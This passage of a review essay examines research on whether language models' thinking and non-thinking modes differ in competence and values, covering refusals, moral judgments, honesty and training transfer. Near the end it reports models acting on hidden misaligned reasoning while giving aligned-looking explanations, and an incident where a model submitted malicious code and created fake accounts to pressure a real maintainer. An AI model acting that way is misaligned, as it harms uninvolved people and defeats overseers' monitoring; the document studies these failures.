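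This experiment also did not directly vary the amount of computation, because the examples in both styles were the same length. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, varied it by inserting between 16 and 8,192 filler tokens, such as spaces or full stops, before the model answered. Filler gives the network more positions to compute at but no written intermediate results. On multiple-choice questions, the smallest model they tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained up to 12.4 percentage points. Larger models generally gained less.

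In these results, accuracy doesn't improve smoothly with computation. With more than 1,024 filler tokens, it nearly always fell to between 20% and 30%, about what guessing among four options would give. The type of filler also mattered, and for most models more than 64 padding tokens severely reduced accuracy. A theorem by He and colleagues also limits what filler can do on long sequential problems, however well a model learns to use it. Written reasoning seems to help mainly by storing useful results, so a continuum of reasoning would have to involve more than the amount of computation.

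### Shopping agents and nudges

Tests of real choices can also show whether the modes make different errors. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) studied nudges in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*. Nudges steer people's choices by changing how options appear, without removing any. The researchers had 3,600 agents, which were language models operating a web browser, shop in a simulated online grocery. Each agent chose one of two products in each of six categories, for 21,600 choices in all.

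The agents ran on six models, one larger and one smaller from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with reasoning either off or set to high. A third of the agents saw no nudge. Another third found one product in each category already selected, and the rest saw a label naming one product as having the highest customer satisfaction. Halimeh and colleagues expected the preselection to work through Type 1 processing, because accepting it takes no thought, and the label to work through Type 2 processing, because an agent has to read and consider it.

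| | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
| Chose the preselected product | 92% | 86% |
| Chose the product with the label | 96% | 98% |

Reasoning roughly halved the odds that agents kept the preselected product. It raised the odds that they chose the labelled one by about 70%, which amounts to only two percentage points because nearly all of them followed the label anyway.

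These opposite effects fit the idea that the two modes have different weaknesses, but they mostly came from different models. Reasoning reduced the effect of the preselection mainly in the larger models, most of all in Gemini 3.5 Flash, where the share of preselected products fell from 84% to 48%. It increased the effect of the label mainly in the smaller models. In GPT-5.4-mini, for example, the share of labelled products rose from 91% to 99%, while the full-size GPT-5.4 showed no such rise. Halimeh and colleagues hadn't predicted this split and call it tentative.

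A single process could also explain the results. Customer satisfaction is relevant to choosing groceries, so following the label isn't clearly an error. Preselection gives no information about quality. An agent that considers more evidence should therefore give more weight to the label and less to the preselection.

The agents' behaviour only partly matches people's. Halimeh and colleagues adapted the task from a 2021 experiment by Moritz Ingendahl and colleagues, in which both nudges influenced human shoppers, but less than they influenced the agents. People less inclined to effortful thinking were slightly more likely to accept the preselected product. This effect was in the same direction as in the agents, but it was weak and inconsistent. Halimeh and colleagues caution that comparing people with different dispositions isn't the same as turning a model's reasoning on or off. They tested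 only the two extreme settings, so their results can't show whether the effects would build up gradually at intermediate levels of effort.

Some errors are the same in both modes. *Trust, but Don't Verify* tested how Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-32B evaluate sources, and found that they responded to whether a source sounded methodical but very little to whether its statistics were possible. On its measure of how the models treated a source, impossible statistics scored within 0.03 of valid ones, with thinking on or off. Thinking did change how much the presentation mattered, by amounts that varied by model. This shared error suggests that the two modes share at least the first assessment of a source, and that later reasoning builds on that assessment without checking it.

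Thinking can also introduce errors. *SyntaxBench* attributes some of the cases in which thinking hurt performance to variation in answer format, which does more harm than good on tasks a model has nearly mastered. A model with no separate mechanism for thinking could still make such mistakes only when it thinks.

### Separating knowledge from reasoning

Behaviour is consistent with several explanations, so some researchers have looked for the two kinds of reasoning inside the network. Yang, Gao and Wu (*Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, AAAI 2026) gave 15 models the same multiple-choice questions under two prompts, one asking for an immediate answer and the other asking the model to reason first. They treated the accuracy of the immediate answers as a measure of knowledge and the change in accuracy with reasoning as a measure of reasoning.

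On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 67.8% fast and 71.8% slow. Reasoning corrected 36.5% of its wrong answers but spoiled 11.4% of its right ones, which gives

0.365 × 32.2 − 0.114 × 67.8 = 4.0 percentage points.

On average across the models, reasoning raised scores by 19 points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics, but lowered them by 1.4 in history and 3 in political science. This supports the view that the best amount of reasoning depends on the subject. The results are weaker evidence for a division into two phases, because the calculation assumes that slow thinking starts from the fast answer and then adjusts it. A model that ignored its first answer and guessed again among four options would correct 25% of its wrong answers and change 75% of its right answers to wrong ones. The smallest Llama model corrected 29% of its wrong answers and changed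 53% of its right ones to wrong, so much of what looks like adjustment in that model could be chance.

Yang and colleagues then compared each layer's internal values under the two prompts in a Qwen and a Llama model. The values stayed similar in the lower layers and diverged in the higher ones. The researchers interpret this to mean that the lower layers handle knowledge and the higher ones handle reasoning. But they changed only the prompt, not the layers themselves. The higher layers prepare the next token, which might be "B" after a prompt for an immediate answer and "First" after a prompt for reasoning. These layers' values would probably diverge even if the model used the same mechanism for both prompts.

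Other internal measurements don't follow a simple scale from fast to slow either. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) uses a score that rises when a network's internal values change more at each step. On one set of problems, the score for Qwen3-4B rose from the base model (trained only to predict text) to non-thinking mode and then to thinking mode. On the GPQA science questions, the score was highest in non-thinking mode, which produced the shortest answers. The paper suggests that non-thinking mode had compressed the reasoning into fewer tokens, while the longer answers mixed reasoning with recalling facts. If so, a short answer can involve more intense computation per token than a long one, though the kind of computation may be the same.

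### Suppressing parts of the reasoning

Intervening on the network gives stronger evidence about what its parts do. Cheng, Lu and colleagues did this in *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), with a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek's R1. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that express a model's internal values as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers then try to interpret each feature from the text that activates it.

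Cheng and colleagues found that a few features were very active in thinking mode, and the most active one responded to phrases like "let's see" and "this approach isn't working". In non-thinking mode the activity was more evenly spread, and the leading feature responded to mathematical notation. This difference suggests two kinds of processing, though some of it may come from the autoencoders used to find the features. The researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each mode, with different amounts of data and different settings, and two autoencoders can describe the same process with different features. The model had also never learned a non-thinking mode, and the researchers produced one by leaving its thinking block empty.

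They then suppressed three of the most active features while the model was thinking. Suppressing one made the model's output 454% longer and highly repetitive, with 34 more expressions such as "wait" and "let me think" per 1,000 tokens. Suppressing another reduced these expressions by 19 per 1,000 tokens. In all three cases, the model used much less mathematical notation and put its final answer in the required box at most 10% of the time.

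Cheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning and formatting share mechanisms and that there is no "standalone reasoning module". The damage to formatting supports the claim of shared mechanisms. But they intervened only in thinking mode, which doesn't show whether fast answers depend on the same features. Suppressing the features in both modes would have tested for a double dissociation.

### Steering a base model into reasoning

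Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, 2025) tried to get slow reasoning from a base model, meaning one without reasoning training. They sorted the sentences a reasoning model writes into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category they found a steering vector, a list of numbers that, when added to the base model's internal values, makes it more likely to write that kind of sentence.

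The base model then wrote solutions while the reasoning model processed the same text. When the two models predicted different next tokens, the program used the reasoning model's internal values to determine which category should come next and added that category's vector to the base model. Otherwise, the base model continued without intervention. The table shows accuracy on the MATH-500 problems for three reasoning models, all built from the same 32-billion-parameter base model.

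| Reasoning model | How it learned to reason | Base model | Base model with steering | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
| R1-Distill | Imitating R1 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |
| QwQ | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% |

Steering closed about 60% of the gap for the first model and 15% for each of the others. Across models of various sizes and three sets of maths problems, it closed an average of 76% of the gap after reinforcement learning and 11% after imitation. The models trained by reinforcement learning needed steering on only about 5% to 12% of tokens.

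Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, whereas imitation teaches it new ones. In the first case, slow reasoning is one or more switches on shared mechanisms. Control experiments in two of the reinforcement-learning pairs support this. Choosing the category at random cut the share of the gap recovered from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and random vectors made the base model perform worse than it did unsteered.

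The reasoning model still decided when to steer and in which direction, so some of its skill at the problem may have come from those decisions. The low figure for imitation could mean that those models had new mechanisms, or that the method failed to find the right vectors, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. An earlier paper, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), found vectors in R1-Distill models that control backtracking, expressions of uncertainty and the testing of examples. Slow reasoning in those models includes several behaviours that researchers can adjust separately, which doesn't look much like a single System 2.

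The difference between the training methods matters for hybrid models. The largest Qwen3 models learned by imitation before reinforcement learning, so they resemble QwQ more than Open-Reasoner-Zero. The smaller ones acquired both modes from the larger ones through fine-tuning and distillation. Thinking mode in a hybrid may therefore do more than activate what the base model could already do. But a newly learned skill needn't be limited to thinking mode, since the same weights also produce the non-thinking answers.

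### Blending the weights

If a separate module produced slow reasoning, the weights of a thinking model and a direct one might differ in only a small part of the network. *The Thinking Spectrum* (Lan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared two pairs of the separate thinking and direct models that Alibaba released in July and August 2025, and found differences throughout the network. The overall difference was 7.9% of the size of the direct model's weights in the 4-billion-parameter pair and 3.8% in the 30-billion pair, compared with about 0.6% in two pairs of ordinary fine-tuned models that others had merged successfully.

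Lan and colleagues then discarded a random half of the differences and doubled the rest to compensate. The resulting models almost completely lost the ability to produce language. Lan and colleagues conclude that deep thinking is a coordinated adjustment across the network rather than a "plug-and-play module".

The spread of the differences supports that conclusion better than the collapse does. Discarding or doubling the differences shifts every weight by the full size of its difference, and a random disturbance that large might break a model however it organises its reasoning. The spread rules out a small detachable module but not a second mechanism, because two distinct mechanisms could each involve weights throughout the network.

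Blending the two models was much less destructive. Lan and colleagues took weighted averages of the two, as SK Telecom did to build A.X K1, and varied the thinking model's share, λ, from 0 to 1. Larger values generally gave longer answers and higher accuracy on reasoning problems, though some blends were more accurate than the thinking model and gave shorter answers. On the 4-billion-parameter pair, *OckBench* (2025) reports accuracy of 13.5% for the direct model, 20.0% for a blend and 22.0% for the thinking model.

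Separate models can still be useful. *ThinkSwitch* (2026) trains a direct model on a thinking model's final answers, without the reasoning, then uses blending to transfer what the direct model learned to the thinking model. The thinking model kept its advantage on harder mathematics, which is consistent with the limits on what a model can do without writing intermediate steps.

Lan and colleagues also found ranges in which a slight change in λ sharply altered the model's behaviour. They call these "phase changes". A single mechanism can produce them, so they don't necessarily show a jump between two kinds of reasoning. Suppose a blend has a fixed probability of ending its reasoning after each token. If that probability rises from 0.1% to 1%, the average length of its reasoning falls from 1,000 tokens to 100.

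Individual answers would again be more informative than averages. Near one of these jumps, a blend that switches between two modes should produce one group of short answers and another of long ones. If only the probability of stopping has changed, answer lengths should form a single wide range that shifts with λ.

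## Do the fast and slow modes of a model act on the same values?

The fragmentation objection matters most if the fast and slow modes have different aims, and evidence about how a model reasons doesn't settle whether they do. If a model protected a stranger's interests in one mode and ignored them in the other, safety tests in one mode would be a poor guide to its behavior in the other. That would be much harder to plan around than a fast mode that makes more mistakes.

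### A fair test

A fair test uses the same weights and the same prompt, changes only the reasoning setting, and samples many answers in each mode. The repeated samples matter because a model's answers vary by chance. If it refuses a request with probability p in one mode and q in the other, one answer from each will conflict with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

If a model refuses a request half the time in both its fast and slow modes, the modes don't differ, but one answer sampled from each will still conflict half the time. If it refuses 90% of the time in both, the answers will conflict 18% of the time.

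The two modes may keep giving different answers over repeated samples even if they act on the same values. As with the train tickets, one mode may have left out a fact that the other used. That is a difference in competence, and pointing out the fact should remove it. If the answers still differ, the modes probably act on different values.

The fast and slow modes may also give different answers because of ordinary sensitivity to context. Models can respond differently to two wordings of the same request, and the marker that selects a mode changes the input. If rewording a request changes the answer as often as switching modes does, the difference between modes may have little to do with fast and slow thinking.

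### Refusals

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) came close to testing this in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* They gave four open reasoning models 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones, and sampled 32 answers to each with thinking and 32 without. Only one of the four, Qwen3-8B, is a hybrid. For 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request, the majority of answers went the same way (refusal or compliance) with and without thinking. With 32 samples, chance should reverse the majority only when a model refuses a request about half the time.

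Where thinking changed the outcome, three models, including Qwen3-8B, tended to comply more, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more. Thinking didn't make any model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

A simple calculation shows why this might point to values. Say a model gains 1 point for helping with a harmless request and loses 4 for helping with a harmful one. If p is the probability that the request is harmful, helping is worthwhile when

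(1 − p) − 4p > 0, or p < 0.2.

If the loss is 9 points, the threshold falls to 0.1. A request with a 15% chance of being harmful gets help under one scoring rule and a refusal under the other. Better judgment about which requests are harmful would reduce both kinds of error, but changing the threshold reduces one and increases the other. The results of Ri and colleagues look more like a change in threshold. But thinking could produce the same pattern without any change in values if it lowered the model's estimate of the danger, for example by finding innocent reasons for the request.

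Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Two Modes*, found larger differences in three hybrid models that accept images as well as text. They classed the models' answers to 384 difficult harmful requests as safe or unsafe.

| Model | Unsafe only when thinking | Unsafe only when not thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 24.5% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.4% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 19.5% | 5.2% |

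They took one answer per mode, so some of these conflicts are probably due to chance. But if the modes were equally safe, chance would produce about as many conflicts in each direction, so the surplus of 14 to 22 percentage points in the thinking column is good evidence of a real difference.

But thinking sometimes makes a model safer. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that it made the smallest Qwen3 model riskier, mid-sized ones safer, and the 235-billion-parameter one riskier. If slow thinking brought its own values, we wouldn't expect its effect on safety to reverse twice within one family of models.

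The two modes also seem to share much of the decision whether to refuse. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's activations at the first token of its thinking. It predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. But *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that fixing a particular chain of thought makes the outcome much less variable, and concludes that the model doesn't make the whole decision before it reasons. These findings can both be right if the prompt makes the model lean strongly one way and the reasoning settles the cases that remain open.

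### Moral judgments

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios, each three times with thinking on and three times with it off. The scenarios included trolley problems, in which someone can save several people by letting one die. Each model gave a yes-or-no verdict and chose a label for its ethical approach, such as utilitarian (judging by consequences) or deontological (judging by duties). The table compares the most common answer in each mode.

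| Model | Verdict changed | Ethical label changed | Average thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

Some of these changes are probably due to chance too. Within a single mode, a model's three verdicts disagreed on up to seven of the 100 scenarios. Three samples are also too few to settle a close call reliably. If a model says yes 80% of the time in both modes, the two modes' majority verdicts will still differ in 19% of comparisons.

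Madur presented ten of the scenarios in two wordings, and no model changed its verdict on more than one of them in either mode. Switching modes did not appear to affect verdicts more than rewording did, though ten pairs are too few for a precise comparison. The low figures for Claude and Gemini may also reflect how little the setting changed, since Claude hardly thought at all and Gemini's "instant" setting still used minimal thinking.

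Thinking seemed to help some models apply the same standard to different people. Another ten scenarios came in three versions that differed only in a personal detail, such as nationality or age. DeepSeek's verdict changed with the detail in three of the ten scenarios without thinking and in one with thinking, while GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 each went from two scenarios to one. This looks more like an improvement in competence than a change in values, although the difference is only one or two scenarios per model.

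Madur also tested the five models on 21 scenarios that had divided them, and found that they agreed more after thinking. But Madur chose those scenarios because the models disagreed about them, so some of the disagreement would probably have disappeared on a second attempt even without thinking.

### Honesty and tact

In *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026), models choose between an honest and a deceptive option. In one dilemma, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost that person a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. The models either chose at once or deliberated first, for up to 64 sentences. They favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they chose at once, and more often when they deliberated. Yuan and colleagues note that people, by contrast, tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate.

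The models don't seem to have reasoned their way to honesty. When another model read the reasoning with the decision removed, it correctly predicted the decision in about 97% of the cases that ended in honesty but only about 53% of those that ended in deception, no better than guessing. Rewording the dilemma, sampling again or adding random noise to the network also reversed deceptive choices much more often than honest ones.

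This fragility could raise honesty without any change in values. For example, if a disturbance reversed 40% of deceptive choices and 5% of honest ones, a model that started with 80 honest choices out of 100 would end with 84, because 76 would stay honest and 8 deceptive ones would become honest. Deliberation might be just another disturbance. In the main experiments, the researchers also told models to deliberate rather than using trained thinking modes, so the prompt changed along with the amount of reasoning.

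Murthy and Qian (2025), in *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, describe a study at Harvard that tried to measure values more directly. It borrows a model of polite speech from psychology, in which a speaker chooses a remark by its total score:

ω₁ × information + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × appearance.

Here "appearance" is how well the remark conveys the impression the speaker wants to give, and the weights ω show how much each goal matters. For example, if a friend bakes an awful cake, "It was terrible" might score 1 for information and 0 for kindness, while "It wasn't amazing" scores 0.6 for each. Leaving appearance aside, a speaker who gives information a weight of 0.8 and kindness 0.2 prefers the blunt remark, by 0.8 to 0.6, while a speaker who weights them equally prefers the tactful one, by 0.6 to 0.5. The researchers inferred the weights that best explained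 language models' choices.

In the Claude and GPT families, reasoning models gave more weight to information than their non-reasoning counterparts. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the study varied either the reasoning budget or the model version, and different versions may have been trained differently. A second experiment varied the training instead, combining two starting models, two sets of feedback and two training methods. The choice of starting model had more lasting effects than the feedback or the method.

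Instructions also had a large effect. When told to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback, models from every family shifted toward flattery, and the shift was sharpest between no reasoning and a little reasoning. The weights therefore describe how a model behaves under particular instructions. A difference in weights between modes is interesting, but it is weak evidence that the modes have different lasting values.

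### Does training one mode change the other?

Shared weights are a reason to expect that training one mode will also change the other. The small model described earlier computes w + v × m, where m is 0 in fast mode and 1 in slow mode. If both weights start at 0 and a developer trains only the slow mode, toward a target of 4, every step changes w and v equally, and both end at 2. The slow mode then gives 4, and the fast mode's output has moved from 0 to 2 without any training of its own.

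Something similar happens to reasoning skill in real models. Rewarding Qwen3 for direct answers, for example, brought back its thinking style. Zhu and colleagues traced much of that effect in the 8-billion-parameter model to eight directions in the internal values at each layer, chosen because they separate the two modes. Resetting the internal values along those directions to what they were before training removed 75% of the gain in accuracy.

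Safe behaviour may carry over too. In one experiment in *One Model, Two Modes*, Chao Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B only on answers from its thinking mode. They scored each mode on a combination of safety and willingness to answer harmless requests. Before training, non-thinking mode scored 74.4 and thinking mode 61.5. Afterwards the lower of the two scores was 78.3, so non-thinking mode gained at least 3.9 points without any training of its own, though 3.9 points is a small gain for a test of this size.

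Bad behaviour learned in one mode can also appear in the other. Researchers fine-tuned reasoning models on harmful answers with thinking switched off, and the models also behaved harmfully with it switched on. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports that even fine-tuning on maths made some models more responsive to malicious requests. But a model can also learn to associate a behaviour with the marker for one mode, especially if its training includes good answers in the other. Developers therefore can't assume that a fault will appear in both modes, or that fixing it in one will fix it in the other.

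In their full method, Chao Wang and colleagues trained both modes together and judged their final answers by the same standard. This cut the gap between the modes' rates of unsafe answers from 14–22 percentage points to 3–4. The modes still gave conflicting results on 16% to 18% of the difficult requests, but the unsafe answers in these conflicts were split much more evenly between the two modes, so many of the conflicts may be due to chance.

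Agreement between modes isn't enough. An older safety method, VLGuard, reduced the gap between Qwen3.5-9B's modes to 1.8 points, but the model then answered only 8.7% of harmless requests in both modes.

### When reasoning and answer diverge

In thinking mode, a model's reasoning can also be inconsistent with its final answer, because developers often reward only the answer. If raters reward polite replies to customers, a model gets the same reward whether it reasons that the customer deserves courtesy or that the customer is a fool but courtesy scores well. Training therefore favors replies that look good and any reasoning that helps produce them.

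A model can produce harmful reasoning and then give a safe answer. Chao Wang and colleagues found examples, but their totals suggest that this was uncommon in the models they started with. Their results imply that 50% to 55% of final answers to the difficult requests in thinking mode were unsafe. The unsafe rate was 52% to 56% when the reasoning and answer were judged together.

Reasoning can also have little influence on the answer. Ri and colleagues looked for places where a model's written reasoning switched between leaning toward refusal and toward compliance. About 74% of these switches came when the outcome was already almost certain. In other cases the reasoning does influence the answer, but the model's explanation conceals this. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) gave models artificial, clearly misaligned reasoning and found that they could act on it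 while giving explanations that looked aligned.

Some alignment researchers propose separating reasoning from presentation. One model, the reasoner, would work through the problem, and another, the presenter, would turn the result into a reply. Only the presenter would be trained on ratings of tone and tact. The main argument for this is that the reasoner would have no incentive to make its thoughts look good, so people monitoring them would be more likely to see why it reached its conclusion. In a single model, the same weights produce both the reasoning and the reply, so training for pleasing replies could also make the reasoning more guarded.

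The main argument against separating the reasoner from the presenter is that the presenter might learn to please people by misreporting what the reasoner concluded. Developers would then have deliberately created a fragmented system. They could reduce this risk by also rewarding the presenter for accuracy, checked against the reasoner's text. Separation also wouldn't stop the reasoner from learning to cheat if cheating scored better, although monitors might spot it more easily.

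Chao Wang and colleagues train a single model but reward its reasoning and its answer separately. The tokens of a safe answer get a reward of 0.6 even if the reasoning before it was unsafe, but the tokens of the unsafe reasoning get −0.4. Penalizing the reasoning makes sense if users can read it, because it might itself contain dangerous instructions. Supporters of a separate reasoner would object that the penalty may teach a model to stop writing down harmful thoughts without changing what it does, and a judge that reads only the text couldn't tell whether this had happened.

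### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

A model can contradict itself even when it reasons at length. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a simulated target but a real internet connection. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

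That October, the institute published its own analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replayed the incident in a simulation, starting from a summary of the model's work just before the attack. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then either let the model continue or asked it about the attack. When asked, with about four additions, the model said more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. When allowed to continue, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause harm, although this result depended partly on how the researchers phrased the question.

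This conflict was between how Mythos 5 acted during a long task and how it answered a direct question about it, not between fast and slow thinking. The model wrote out its reasoning while it worked, so the attack wasn't a snap judgment. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks. If so, giving its fast and slow modes the same objective wouldn't be enough to remove the conflict.

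A lack of information can't explain the attacks either, because the 16 additions supplied the missing facts. Adding a section with an explicit instruction not to attack had far more effect, reducing attacks to 3 in 25 samples. The model may have given more weight to the limits of its task than to the harm it would do.

The model may also have reasoned badly about the facts. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, all the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Less capable Anthropic models gave fewer of these arguments, so the researchers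 doubt that lack of ability was the cause. They call it "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that favours finishing tasks, but acknowledge that their evidence for the cause is indirect. If they are right, competence and values are hard to separate here, because the model's reasoning errors served its goal.
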